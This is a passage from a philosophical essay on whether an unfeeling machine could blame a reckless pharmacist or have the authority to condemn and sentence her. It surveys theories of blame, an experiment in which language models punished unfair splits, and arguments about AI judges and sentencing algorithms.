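Patients' failures are no easier to apply to machines. Brain damage takes away something that the rest of the patient's brain had come to rely on, whereas a machine's designers can plan for its absence. A program that applied the Code's definitions would not judge the failed poisoner leniently because it felt no horror at her plan, since its instructions would require it to consider what she was trying to do.

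## Is blaming someone a judgement or an emotion?

Suppose a regulator gives a program the file on the reckless pharmacist, who handed over a suspicious box because there was a queue. The program works out what she knew, finds no excuse, and reports that she is highly culpable for the patient's death. The patient's husband agrees with all of it, but he also keeps going over what she did, wants her to admit it, and would cross the road to avoid her. He plainly blames her, but it is less clear whether the program does.

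Judging that someone deserves blame seems to fall short of blaming them. Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, point out that a person can coherently say "I judge him to be blameworthy, but I do not blame him." Philosophers disagree about what the speaker denies by saying "I do not blame him." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sorts their theories by whether they take blame to be mainly a judgement, an emotion, a desire or intention, or a function that several attitudes could serve.

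### A mark in the ledger

On cognitive accounts, blaming someone is only making a certain kind of judgement about them. J. J. C. Smart compared judging people to grading apples, and thought that blame was a bad grade with the added implication that the person was responsible. Michael Zimmerman wrote in 1988 that to blame someone is to judge that there is a debit in their moral ledger and that their moral standing has gone down. Pamela Hieronymi argued in 2004 that it is to judge that they have shown ill will. In this debate, ill will includes disregard, so the pharmacist, who put the queue ahead of the patient's life, can show ill will without wishing him any harm.

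These accounts explain how people can blame someone calmly. A retired pharmacist who reads about the case might conclude, without feeling much, that the woman treated a man's life as less important than a queue. His opinion would probably still hurt her if she heard of it. Hieronymi thinks such judgements have force because we care so much about what other people think of our attitudes towards them.

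The usual objection is that someone can make the judgement without blaming. A criminal may recognise that his partner has done something terrible and admire his nerve. Hanna Pickard adds that people sometimes blame others whom they know to be blameless, as the husband might go on blaming a nurse who he knows did everything right. A cognitive theorist could reply that the husband half believes in the nurse's guilt despite knowing better, which is plausible. The theorist could also reply that the criminal does blame his partner and simply doesn't care about morality, but this means accepting that he blames his partner for the same act he admires him for.

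Gary Watson objected more broadly that these theories make people who blame sound like "moral clerks" who record faults from a detached standpoint. The regulator's program does exactly that, so if a cognitive account is true, the program blames the pharmacist just by judging that she showed ill will. Someone might still doubt that it understands its own report well enough to make a judgement, but its lack of feeling would not rule out blame. Even so, the program's judgement might hurt her only because people will read it.

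### Resentment and indignation

Emotional accounts of blame begin with Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment". In one of his examples, someone treads on another person's hand. It may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident while trying to help or out of contempt, but normally only the contempt causes resentment. Strawson thought people attach great importance to the attitudes behind what others do to them. Kubala (2025), in *Aesthetic Reactive Attitudes and Artistic Responsibility*, calls this concern one of the most fundamental facts about how we treat people.

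The reactive attitude a person has depends on who suffers the ill will and who shows it. If the pharmacist's patient had survived, he might have resented her. A stranger who heard the story would feel indignant, and the pharmacist might feel guilty.

R. Jay Wallace turned this into a theory of holding people responsible. He thinks we hold someone responsible when we feel resentment, indignation or guilt at what they did, or when we judge that such a feeling would be appropriate, but that we blame them only if we have the feeling. The program could judge that indignation would be appropriate, so it could hold the pharmacist responsible in Wallace's sense, but it could not blame her. Other philosophers choose different emotions. Susan Wolf, David Shoemaker and Leonhard Menges emphasise anger, Macalester Bell includes contempt, and Douglas Portmore thinks a feeling of disappointment or disapproval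 is enough.

George Sher objects that people often blame without any such feeling. We can blame Nero for burning Rome without being angry with him, and we can blame people we love without hostility. Wallace replies that in these cases we only judge that the person is blameworthy. His reply is consistent, but it looks rather like a decision about how to use the word "blame". Another reply is that a person can be in an emotional state without experiencing it, a claim the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls plausible but controversial. For example, someone can be angry with her brother for a week without feeling angry every minute.

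Hieronymi objects instead that an unpleasant disturbance seems too slight to give blame its weight. She thinks the weight comes from the judgement inside the emotion, and that the judgement can occur without the disturbance. Wallace answers that the emotion changes what the judgement means. His answer has some merit, because "You knew the box looked wrong" is an accusation when the husband says it but a finding when an auditor does.

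If blame requires felt emotion, an unfeeling machine cannot blame anyone. Madva (2019) reads theories inspired by Strawson as putting felt emotions at the centre of moral responsibility. He was replying to Neil Levy, who had argued that responsibility requires consciousness only in the sense of having information available for deliberation, speech and action. Madva thinks Levy's view assumes from the start that Strawson's followers are wrong. The reply about unfelt anger does little to show that an unfeeling machine could blame, because the woman who is angry with her brother will feel that anger again when he telephones. On an emotional account, the machine would need an emotion that it could never feel.

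### Artificial reactive attitudes

*Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya, 2024) challenges the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they cannot have feelings. Vaidya suggests that feeling is not essential to anger, so a machine with artificial general intelligence (roughly, one as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks) could be angry by making the judgements that constitute anger. He does not claim to have proved that machines can have emotions, only that people have accepted the common argument too easily.

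Anyone who wants to use this to show that a machine could blame faces a problem. Suppose that being angry with the pharmacist consists in judging that she wronged the patient, that she had no excuse, and that it matters. If those judgements are enough for anger, the emotional account of blame becomes a cognitive account, and Sher and Wallace no longer disagree about what blame is. If they aren't enough, anger requires something else, and the obvious candidate is a feeling.

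Another candidate is what the emotion does. Resentment keeps a person's attention on the offence and pushes them to demand an explanation. It usually fades when they discover an excuse, and it may soften after an apology. A machine might have an internal state that did all this, and such a state would be an artificial reactive attitude. The sentencing program whose "indignation" rises with each lie does not qualify, because its score would stay just as high if it learned that the defendant had lied to protect a child. A reactive attitude responds to the will behind the act, so the score would have to fall.

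Such a machine might have no interests of its own, in which case nobody could wrong it and it would have nothing to resent. This would not rule out indignation, which is on behalf of others. Strawson thought that the personal and impersonal attitudes belong together in human beings, and he described someone who resented injuries to himself but never minded injuries to others as a kind of moral solipsist. An indignant machine would be the opposite case, minding injuries to others but none to itself. It would be strange in much the same way as people who shrug off insults to themselves but are furious about cruelty to others, and nobody doubts that those people blame.

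A harder question is why emotional theorists thought that blame needed emotion. In answering Hieronymi, Wallace appealed to what the emotion expresses and said little about sensations. This seems to leave room for blame by a machine whose indignation shaped what it said and did. But the husband's accusation matters to the pharmacist because he really minds, and it would lose much of its meaning if she learned that he was an actor who had never met her patient. An artificial reactive attitude might do everything that indignation does and still lack that significance for her, unless minding something can consist in what a state does. Functionalists about the mind would say that it can, but anyone who thinks that minding must feel like something would disagree, and the theory of blame cannot settle that dispute.

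### Models that pay to punish

Some language models already behave as if they were indignant. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had people and models play a game that economists use to study punishment by outsiders. Two players earn 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, splits the points either equally or in their own favour, from 16–14 up to 20–10. An observer with 10 points can then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. The observer gains nothing by this, and each of the 60 rounds involves a new pair of players, so the observer wouldn't benefit from teaching a divider to be fairer.

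In the main experiment, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults played the observer. Four models released between January 2024 and May 2025 took the same role, each run 1,017 times. Each run began with a description of one of the human participants, including age, gender, and scores on questionnaires about traits such as sensitivity to injustice. After seeing the split, and again after deciding whether to punish, people and models rated how pleasant their emotion was and how strongly aroused they were, each on a scale from −100 to 100.

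The models reported more unpleasant emotions about unfair splits than people did, by 19 to 48 points on average, and they punished more often. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, and the price generally made less difference to them. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more when it cost more. The price mattered to people even though someone who never punished would have kept only 600 points, worth six yuan.

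Reported emotion was also more strongly correlated with punishment in most of the models than in people. The correlation between how pleasant the emotion was and how often the participant punished was −0.19 for people, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. Only GPT-3.5, at −0.10, had a weaker correlation than people.

This correlation could have a common cause. A very unequal split, or a profile describing somebody who hates injustice, might increase both the reported outrage and the punishment without either affecting the other. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing rounds in which participants reported their emotions with rounds in which they weren't asked to. Reporting an emotion made both people and models more likely to punish, and the increase was larger in every model except o3-mini than in people. People also punished more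 after reporting an emotion than after solving a maths problem on the same grid, so the extra task alone does not explain the increase in people. Liu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that models use emotion in moral decisions, and they say it rules out the possibility that models merely inherited the link from their training text.

That last claim goes too far. When a model reports an emotion, the number becomes part of the text from which it produces its decision. Its training data includes many stories and forum posts in which people say they are outraged and then act on it. A model that had learned this pattern would punish more after writing "−80", whether or not the number described anything inside it. To test whether the written number itself affects punishment, researchers could replace the model's report with a random number and see whether punishment followed it.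 They could also look inside the model for a state that is present before the report and influences both the report and the decision. Liu and colleagues also recommend examining the models' internal processes, and say it is unclear which of these processes allow the models to use emotion.

Finding such a state would show that the model had a functional emotion, which the experiment does not yet show, but it would not show that the model felt anything. When people say they are angry and then punish, we believe them partly because we are built like them and know what we feel when we say it. We have no such reason to believe a model. It learned to describe anger from people who were angry, so we should expect its reports to be convincing whether or not it feels anything.

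The results count against the idea that a machine without feelings would be a mild judge. These models punished a difference of two points as if it were a serious wrong, while those in the kidney study tended not to find fault with anybody. A model that behaved like the four in this game might treat the pharmacist who skipped one check much like the one who skipped a hundred.

### Wishing that she had checked

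Sher's own theory, from 2006, adds a desire to the judgement. To blame the pharmacist is to believe that she acted wrongly and to want her not to have done it. The desire must come from a general commitment to morality. A shareholder who wishes she had checked the box only because the lawsuit will be expensive does not blame her. According to Sher, the belief and the desire together explain why people who blame tend to get angry, tell the offender off and want an apology. Someone can have these tendencies without feeling angry or doing anything, as most people who blame Nero do.

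Angela Smith doubts that this belief and desire are enough for blame. The mother of a man who has committed a crime may believe that he did wrong and deeply wish that he hadn't, but not blame him. Hieronymi argues that their link with anger and reproach is too loose, since people can affirm their commitment to morality without being hostile to anyone. Sher could reply that the mother does blame her son, but love stops her from showing it. He already thinks that people can blame those they love without hostile feelings. But if her blame never leads her to reproach him, even in private, it is hard to say how it differs from sorrow.

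To meet Sher's conditions, a machine would need an unusual kind of desire, one about the past that no plan can satisfy. The regulator's program may have the goal of reducing deaths from dispensing errors, but that goal concerns the future. The program could rank what happened below what would have happened if the pharmacist had checked the box, much as the formulas for blameworthiness do. But a chess program can also rank its current position below the one a better move would have produced, and few people would say that it wishes it had played differently.

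The ranking might count as a desire because of how it connects with the rest of what the machine does. The program might keep raising the case unprompted, press for an admission of fault, and give up other goals to protect patients in new situations. If desires can consist in tendencies like these, then on Sher's account an unfeeling machine could blame the pharmacist, though a program that only scores her and moves on to the next file does not blame her.

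### A relationship that has changed

T. M. Scanlon proposed in 2008 that blame is a change in a relationship. In his best-known example, a man learns that his close friend Joe laughed along at a party while others made cruel jokes about him, and even told them some of the man's secrets. If the man judges that Joe has damaged the friendship, he judges him blameworthy. He blames Joe if he also revises his attitudes because of that judgement, perhaps by no longer confiding in him or caring about his company, and he may do this without ever raising his voice. The patient's husband could blame the pharmacist in the same way, if he had trusted her for years and no longer takes her advice or wishes her well.

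Wallace says that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame", because a person can withdraw from a relationship without condemnation. Wolf offers the reverse case, a hot-tempered and loving family whose members blame each other loudly but whose relationships stay the same. Sher points out that the victim of a car theft usually has no relationship with the thief. Scanlon replies that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another, and that the thief has damaged it. This answers Sher only if that relationship is substantial enough for the theft to change it.

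Suppose the pharmacy's computer had let the pharmacist override its warnings, but after the death it also requires a colleague's signature. It has changed how it deals with her because of what she did, but it might do the same with a barcode scanner that kept misreading labels. On Scanlon's view, the change counts as blame only if it responds to the meaning of what she did, and not just to a higher risk of error. One test is whether the computer would treat her differently if her mistake had come from failing eyesight. The risk of another error might be just as great, but she would not have shown any disregard for the patient.

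A programmer could make the computer pass that test, but it would be harder to give it a relationship that she could damage. The husband can withdraw trust and goodwill, whereas the computer, if it never wished her well, can withdraw only permissions. On this account, an unfeeling machine could blame someone if it counted as a party to the moral relationship. That seems to require having concern for others and making claims on them, which is much more than being able to reason.

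### Protest and conversation

Because each of these accounts has counterexamples, some philosophers define blame by its purpose. Smith accepts that blame may involve changing one's attitudes as Scanlon describes, but thinks the change is blame only when it is a protest. The husband is protesting if he moves his prescriptions elsewhere because he refuses to treat what happened as acceptable, but not if he moves them because the other pharmacy is nearer.

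Michael McKenna thinks of blame as a move in a conversation. In an example that Brink and Nelkin take from him, Leslie tells a prejudiced joke, Daphne blames her, and Leslie then acknowledges the offence, apologises and asks for forgiveness. Daphne could blame her with an indignant remark or by not inviting her to lunch, so no particular emotion or gesture is essential. Miranda Fricker also treats communicated blame as the central case, and says its point is to make the offender feel remorse. Both theories explain why blame takes such different forms, which is harder to explain on the other theories.

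The standard objection is that people blame in private. They blame the dead, and colleagues to whom they will never say a word. McKenna agrees that private blame is more common, but thinks we understand it by reference to spoken blame. Fricker thinks private blame still has an element of communication. Brink and Nelkin are not persuaded. They argue that a silent promise makes sense only because we can imagine somebody saying it aloud to the other person, whereas blame seems more like sadness, which people also express but nobody explains by starting from the expression. They also worry that understanding blame as part of a conversation would count too many things as blame. Daphne might sincerely ask whether Leslie realised how the joke would sound, which would be a natural next step in the conversation, but she would not yet be blaming anyone.

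A machine could do much of what these accounts require. A chatbot could tell the pharmacist that she had put a man's life at risk to save a few minutes, ask for her explanation, reject "I was busy" as an excuse, and respond differently to an apology. It could aim to make her feel remorse without being able to feel it itself, as a doctor can treat a kind of pain that she has never had. But it matters whose protest it would be. A chatbot that writes a letter at the husband's request is more like a placard than the protester carrying it. If the machine accused her on its own initiative, because of its own assessment of what she did, the accusation would be harder to attribute to anyone else. McKenna would also require it to believe that she did wrong and to have some disposition to react negatively. Whether it had the standing to accuse her is a separate question.

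### A dislike with a reason

Brink and Nelkin try to keep what is right in the other accounts. They think the core of all blame is an aversive attitude towards someone, based on the belief that the person is blameworthy. Resentment, reproach and demands for an apology are normal expressions of this attitude, but whether they appear depends on the circumstances. The criminal who admires his partner lacks the aversion, so he doesn't blame his partner. Someone who silently blames a dead parent has both the aversion and the belief, but no opportunity to express them.

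The definition looks circular, since to be blameworthy is to be worthy of blame. Blameworthiness could instead be explained as having done wrong without an excuse or exemption, though deserving a response would then need its own explanation. Whether the machine can blame depends on what "aversive" means. The program could avoid the pharmacist, oppose her return to work and give her interests less weight, all because it had judged her culpable. If that is enough for aversion, it could blame her without feeling anything, but not if an aversive attitude has to be unpleasant to have.

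The table gives each account's verdict on a machine that has already judged the reckless pharmacist culpable.

| Account | What blaming her involves | Could an unfeeling machine do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (Zimmerman, Hieronymi) | Judging that her moral standing has fallen, or that she showed ill will | Yes, if it can really make the judgement |
| Emotional (Strawson, Wallace) | Responding with resentment or indignation | No, if the emotion must be felt; perhaps, if a functional emotion is enough |
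| Belief and desire (Sher) | Believing that she did wrong, and wanting her not to have done it | Perhaps, if it can have such desires without feeling |
| Changed relationship (Scanlon) | Revising one's attitudes towards her because of what she did to the relationship | Only if it is party to a relationship that she can damage |
| Functional (Smith, McKenna, Fricker) | Protesting, or calling on her to answer for what she did | Yes, if the protest is its own and not its user's |
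| Core of blame (Brink and Nelkin) | Having an aversive attitude because one believes her blameworthy | Only if an attitude can be aversive without being felt |

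## Would an unfeeling machine have the authority to condemn or sentence?

A person can be right about a wrongdoer and still lack the authority to condemn her. The dead patient's husband may blame the reckless pharmacist, but he cannot send her to prison. A stranger who shouts at her in the street may have every fact right and still be wrong to do it. Suppose the regulator's program has graded her culpability correctly. On one old view of what a judge should be, the program's lack of feeling is a reason to let it sentence her too.

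### The judge without passions

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that the ideal judge is "divested of all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion". An unfeeling machine would meet this standard. Any of these emotions can spoil a verdict, since a frightened judge may acquit a gangster and a fond one may acquit a friend. *Judges and Their Emotions* (Maroney, 2013) traces the ideal through the Enlightenment, when educated people associated emotion with ignorance and prejudice, to the US Senate hearings of 2009, where Supreme Court nominee Sonia Sotomayor said that judges do not apply feelings to facts. Human judges have never achieved this ideal, and one of them wrote in 1944 that emotionless judges were as mythical as Santa Claus.

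Experiments give the ideal some support. In 1999 Julie Goldberg, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock showed volunteers a video of a crime, then asked them to judge people in unrelated stories who had caused harm. If the criminal in the video went unpunished, angrier volunteers punished the people in the stories more, with little regard for whether the harm was intentional. If the criminal was punished, the volunteers were just as angry, but their anger did not carry over to the stories. A judge who has just seen a violent man go free on a technicality might therefore be too hard on a careless pharmacist.

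Maroney, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks the ideal is wrong as well as unattainable. She argues that every emotion contains a belief about the world. Fear includes the belief that one is in danger, and guilt includes the belief that one has broken a moral rule. A judge who notices what she feels can therefore check whether the belief behind it is true. Emotion also directs attention to what matters and prompts people to act on it. Maroney wants judges to regulate their emotions, as people in many other jobs do, rather than try to eliminate them.

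Maroney makes this case even for anger. In Vanderbilt University's *An angry judge can be a good judge* (2013), she calls anger "the quintessentially judicial emotion" because it involves recognising a wrong, attributing blame and assigning punishment. She does not claim that anger always helps. Maroney (2012) describes a federal judge who invited lawyers to a "kindergarten party" to learn how to practise law, and another who slammed her hand on the bench during a hearing and told a colleague to shut up.

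This is a good defence of human judges, but it is weaker evidence that a judge must have emotions. If anger is valuable because it contains a judgement about wrongdoing, a machine might make that judgement without being angry. A stronger objection to machine judges is Maroney's claim that people reason badly about practical and social matters when their capacity for emotion is damaged. Her evidence includes patients with ventromedial brain damage. Their difficulties are a reason not to want a human judge like Hobbes's, but we can infer little from them about how a machine would reason.

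### Remorse and mercy

A judge also has to assess the offender's attitude since the crime. Martin White's lawyer hoped to get him a shorter sentence by telling the court that he was racked with guilt, and courts in many countries treat remorse as a reason to shorten a sentence. A remorseful offender may be less likely to offend again, and has already accepted some of what the court will tell him.

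Having felt remorse may not help a judge recognise it in others. A defendant who stares at the floor, for example, might be ashamed, bored, medicated or following his lawyer's advice. Susan Bandes, a law professor who studies emotion in the courts, concluded in 2016 that there was no evidence anyone could accurately evaluate remorse in a courtroom. She found better evidence that race and other improper factors interfere with these evaluations. In 2014 Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues published interviews with 23 judges in Connecticut, who disagreed widely about what remorse looks like.

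Human judges may therefore have no advantage here, but it would be hard to build a machine that did better. A programmer could train one on thousands of hearings, but the records would show which defendants the judges had thought remorseful, and nobody knows which ones really were. The machine would learn to reproduce the judges' impressions, including any prejudice in them. It might do better to ignore demeanour and look at what the offender has done since the crime, such as confessing before anyone suspected him or paying the victim back.

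Mercy is even harder to separate from feeling. A merciful judge gives an offender less punishment than he deserves, typically out of compassion for what has happened to him. A program could shorten a dying man's sentence, but if its rules required this for every dying offender, he would be entitled to it, and it would look more like fair treatment than mercy. If the program had discretion, it would need some reason to spare one man and not another. Compassion gives human judges such a reason, though an unreliable one, because they feel it more readily for people who resemble them. People who think a court should sometimes spare someone it could justly punish will want a judge who can feel compassion, though those who think similar cases deserve similar sentences may not mind losing mercy.

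### A life behind the words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a machine has no moral authority of any kind. He begins with an example about moral advice. Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years in poor health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

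Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic decide what is wrong with his car. Nobody thinks Brian and Charles are shallow, but Adam seems to have avoided thinking about something he should have. Sparrow argues that anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but a moral decision belongs to the particular person who faces it. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what he decided, whatever the app told him.

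People ask each other for moral advice, so Sparrow also has to explain why an app is a worse adviser than a friend. He says the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has made the same decision about her own father may have something to tell Adam that a glib acquaintance using the same words would not. Her advice carries weight partly because of the life she has led and partly because she is ready to stand behind her words, which Adam judges from her face and voice as well as from what she says. A machine has no such life or face, so Sparrow thinks its advice can carry no more authority than a book's.

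Finally, Sparrow argues that a decision can be the machine's own, in the way that Adam's is his, only if it makes sense to imagine the machine regretting it. Guilt would have to be able to blight the machine's life, and forgiveness to transform it. He thinks we could believe this only of something whose body and face let us tell real remorse from pretence. However many times a machine apologised, we would still doubt that its remorse was real.

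Sparrow's argument only partly applies to a courtroom. A judge who sentences the pharmacist is deciding what happens to somebody else, and the legal system tries to make that decision impersonal. If the judge falls ill, a colleague can take over, and a sentence is just as binding if the judge is young and shallow. Legal authority comes from the office, and nothing in Sparrow's argument shows that only people with a certain kind of life can hold that office. His argument is stronger when applied to the speech that often accompanies a sentence. When a judge tells the pharmacist that she betrayed a man who trusted her, the words carry weight partly because the judge has trusted people and could have betrayed them.

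Sparrow probably puts too much weight on faces. A letter from someone Adam has never met might change his mind, and people with facial paralysis can feel remorse and convince others of it. Sparrow could answer that we believe them because we already know what remorse is like in humans. In that case, the machine's problem is that it does not share a human life, and an expressive face would not help.

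Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, answers with another version of Adam's story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of what he does. Adam is distraught, time is short, and he realises that nobody alive knows his values better than Hal. In this version, asking Hal no longer seems foolish, and Adam is still responsible. Gogoshin adds that most moral failures come from weakness, selfishness or inattention rather than ignorance, and that a machine may be better than people at following its own advice. Humans may need remorse to notice what matters morally and be moved by it, but a machine might do both in some other way.

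Hal is helpful because Adam wants to act on his own values, but the pharmacist has not asked for help in living by hers. A court holds her to standards that she may reject, and Gogoshin concedes that Hal may have no values of its own. So the example supports a machine as an adviser but has little bearing on a machine as a judge. Gogoshin also points out that a message on a tea towel can deserve serious thought whoever printed it, and this applies more directly to the pharmacist. If a machine gives good reasons for calling her reckless, she ought to consider them, though she could still deny that she owes the machine an answer.

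### Vouching for a verdict

In a later paper, *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) doubt that a machine can even assert that the pharmacist was reckless. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit to defending it if anyone challenges it and to acting as though it were true. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not really grasped what she said.

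Only someone others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment. Most philosophers who have considered the question think nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs, and Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine therefore cannot assert anything. They compare the machine to Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. An observer who knows how reliable the parrot is can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not told anyone that. On this view, the program's report on the pharmacist becomes a claim about her only when a human vouches for it.

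Under this argument, the machine could still provide useful evidence. People rely on thermometers even though thermometers assert nothing, and they could likewise rely on a program that reliably identified reckless pharmacists. But someone has to make the accusation. If an inspector calls a pharmacist reckless, she can ask him why and complain if he was careless. If he answers only by citing the program's output, Sparrow and Flenady would say that he has excused himself without justifying the claim.

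They allow that a suitably qualified person who has observed that a machine is reliable can vouch for it without understanding how it works. Reliability is harder to observe for judgments of culpability than for temperature readings. An engineer can check a thermometer against other thermometers, and a forecaster can wait to see whether it rains, but no later event reveals whether the pharmacist was highly or only fairly culpable. The person vouching would have to judge many cases independently and compare those judgments with the program's, so the program could not free people from judging culpability themselves.

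Sparrow and Flenady are less convincing about meaning. They say ChatGPT cannot fully have the concept "red", partly because it cannot stop at a red light. Driverless taxis do stop at red lights, and a language model could control one. Their remaining objection is that nobody could hold the system responsible if it failed to stop, so their argument depends almost entirely on whether machines can be responsible.

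### Standing to blame

Someone who can make accusations may still lack the standing to make a particular one. Suppose the pharmacist's manager tells her off for not checking boxes when he has not checked one in years. What he says may be true, and she may deserve to hear it, but she can fairly reply that he is in no position to say it. R. Jay Wallace argues that a hypocrite lacks standing because he treats people as unequal, exposing others to blame while protecting himself from it.

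Complicity is a second ground for the same reply. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out in 2006 that an accuser may have helped cause the wrong he condemns. If the manager cut the staff until nobody had time to check anything, he is badly placed to condemn her for hurrying, even if he checks every box he handles. Some philosophers add that an accuser must belong to the same moral community as the accused. Members of such a community make demands on each other and accept them in return.

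A machine could come close to hypocrisy, for example if a chatbot that often invents references scolded a student for inventing one. But the chatbot is not protecting itself from blame, and if nobody can hold it responsible, there is no blame for it to avoid. A machine could also contribute to the harm without being fully complicit. If the pharmacy's software had set targets that left the worker four seconds for each box, and then reported her for rushing, she would have a complaint, but it would really be against whoever chose the targets.

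So a machine does not seem to lose its standing as the manager does. But it is doubtful that the machine ever had any, because nobody can make the same demands of it that it makes of them. The pharmacist could tell her manager to look at his own conduct, and he would have to accept the point or answer it. If she said the same to an unfeeling machine, it might produce an apology, but she could not hold it to that apology.

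People value a clean record in an accuser because he could have done wrong and did not. A machine that has never been tired, hurried or afraid of losing its job has not resisted any of the temptations the pharmacist gave in to, so its lack of sins does not make it the perfect accuser. This matters less if the machine speaks for somebody else. A clerk who reads out a court's judgment needs no personal standing, because the court, not the clerk, is condemning the offender.

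### Punishment as condemnation

Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses the community's resentment and disapproval as well as making offenders suffer. A parking fine may be harder on a driver than a short sentence is on a prisoner, but only the sentence expresses this condemnation. Feinberg thought the expression had several uses, such as showing that the state does not tolerate the crime and clearing innocent people of suspicion. Robert Nozick added that the severity of a punishment shows the offender how wrong the act was. Critics reply that a public statement could do all this without locking anyone up.

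In *Justice by Algorithm*, Taylor (2023) avoids that objection by focusing on the judge's choice of sentence. Choosing a sentence condemns the offender without adding to the harsh treatment, so the condemnation can be worthwhile even if the punishment itself needs some other justification. He then imagines Judge Judy, who considers each case and decides on a sentence, and Judge Joe, who always imposes whatever a program recommends. The program is exactly as good as Judy at finding the right sentence, so the difference between the judges cannot lie in the results.

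Taylor thinks Joe's sentences do not condemn anyone. When Judy gives one offender two years and another four, she expresses the view that the second crime was worse. Joe has no view about either crime. He is responsible for deciding to rely on the program, but the individual sentences are not attributable to him because they do not come from his own reasoning and values.

Taylor doubts that requiring judges to make up their own minds after seeing the recommendation would be an adequate remedy, since people tend to trust a computer's advice too much and judges may have no way to examine it. Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that scores an offender's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 using answers to 137 questions. The company that developed it treats its workings as a trade secret.

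Taylor also considers whether the program's designers could do the condemning. If they deliberately make it harsher on some crimes than on others, its sentences express their disapproval. But the disapproval of a few private programmers does little to assure a victim that the community takes her rights seriously. Taylor therefore proposes "meaningful public control", which requires someone with the standing to act for the political community to be morally responsible for every sentencing decision. That person could be a judge, an official who designs the program, or even a private contractor if the state specifies the work closely enough. A program that learns its own rules from data would be harder to justify, because its designers may be unable to explain or foresee what it recommends.

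Critics of this argument question what the choice of sentence adds, since the conviction already condemns the offender and the punishment may do so again. They also deny that a judge must reason out a sentence in order to condemn. Some countries have fixed fines for shoplifting, and a judge who imposes one can still tell the thief that he did wrong. Many American judges disagree with laws that require long terms for repeat offenders, but the sentences they pass under those laws still condemn. Similarly, if a president apologised to a minority that the state had mistreated and let an algorithm calculate the compensation, the apology would seem no less genuine.

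The examples about judges count against Taylor's claim that Joe's sentences are empty, but not against public control. Legislators chose the fixed fine and the long terms for repeat offenders, and they can speak for the community. The apology is a weaker comparison, because the president expresses regret in words and the money is meant to repair a loss. If the sum were supposed to show how wrong the state had been, as the length of a sentence does on Nozick's view, the victims might well mind that nobody in the government had thought about it.

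Taylor requires a human agent who is responsible for the decision, so an unfeeling machine fails the condition. The agent doesn't have to feel anything, and even a bored magistrate qualifies if her sentences reflect her own judgement and she acts for the public. A state can also lack the standing to condemn. Taylor cites Tommie Shelby, who argues that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes should confine itself to containing violence and give up any claim to moral superiority. Taylor thinks that even such a state should keep officials in charge of sentencing rather than hand it to a company's program, because the contradiction is then easier to see.

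### Correlations and reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, thinks an AI judge would be unacceptable even if it always reached the decision that a good human judge would have reached. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can therefore predict, word for word, what any judge will write, and a "syntax monster" that makes the same predictions from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Both become judges, and each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings.

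When Tom asks the reason for the ruling, the Martian can only describe how the particles were arranged, and the monster can only say which words tend to follow which. Neither answer is even meant to justify the ruling. Social scientists sometimes explain human decisions in the same way, for instance by suggesting that judges are harsher before lunch (a finding that other researchers dispute). If a judge gave hunger as her only reason, Tom would be entitled to reject the ruling and refuse to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that AI judges built on correlations share this defect, however accurate they become. An economist's forecast does not, because it isn't expected to justify anything.

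The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that persuasive written reasons are enough, even if they don't explain how the machine reached its result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that the machine does not base its decision on such reasons. He thinks this matters most in hard cases, where the law allows several defensible outcomes and one becomes right partly because a proper procedure selected it. A process that decides by correlation and adds reasons afterwards cannot make an outcome right in this way.

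His argument assumes that a system that runs on correlations cannot also decide for reasons. But a physicist could describe a human judge entirely in terms of particles, and that description would not show that she had ignored the evidence. To know whether a machine decides for reasons, one would have to find out what its verdict depends on. In the experiments that altered small language models' internal states, the models' verdicts seemed to depend partly on intention. This makes the models look less like the syntax monster, though they may not have understood why intention matters. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also limits his claim to systems that work from data, so it does not cover a program that applies section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code as a set of explicit conditions. Such a program could at least show the pharmacist which condition she had met.

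### Comparing sentences

All these objections are meant to apply even if the machine's sentences are as good as a judge's, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish that they are. One test is whether the machine gives the same sentences as human judges. But if a judge's prejudice has added two months to a six-month term, the machine should still give six months. A better test would be whether its sentences are closer than a judge's to what the best theory of punishment requires. But philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and most theories give little guidance on how many months a burglar should serve.

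Ryberg (2025), in *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that we largely lack the ethical resources to compare a judge with a sentencing algorithm. We could reject a program that gave every thief a life sentence, but we could not say whether a program that gave slightly shorter sentences than judges do was an improvement. The difficulty remains if the program only advises, since someone still has to decide whether sentences are better with the advice than without it.

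Some comparisons are possible without knowing the right sentence. If two judges give very different terms for the same crime in the same circumstances, at least one of them is probably wrong. A program that treats the cases alike avoids that inconsistency, though it may still be wrong about both. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* proposes a different standard: whether human or machine judges can better make a legitimate decision. Authority matters under this standard because a sentence of the right length may still be illegitimate if the wrong party imposes it.

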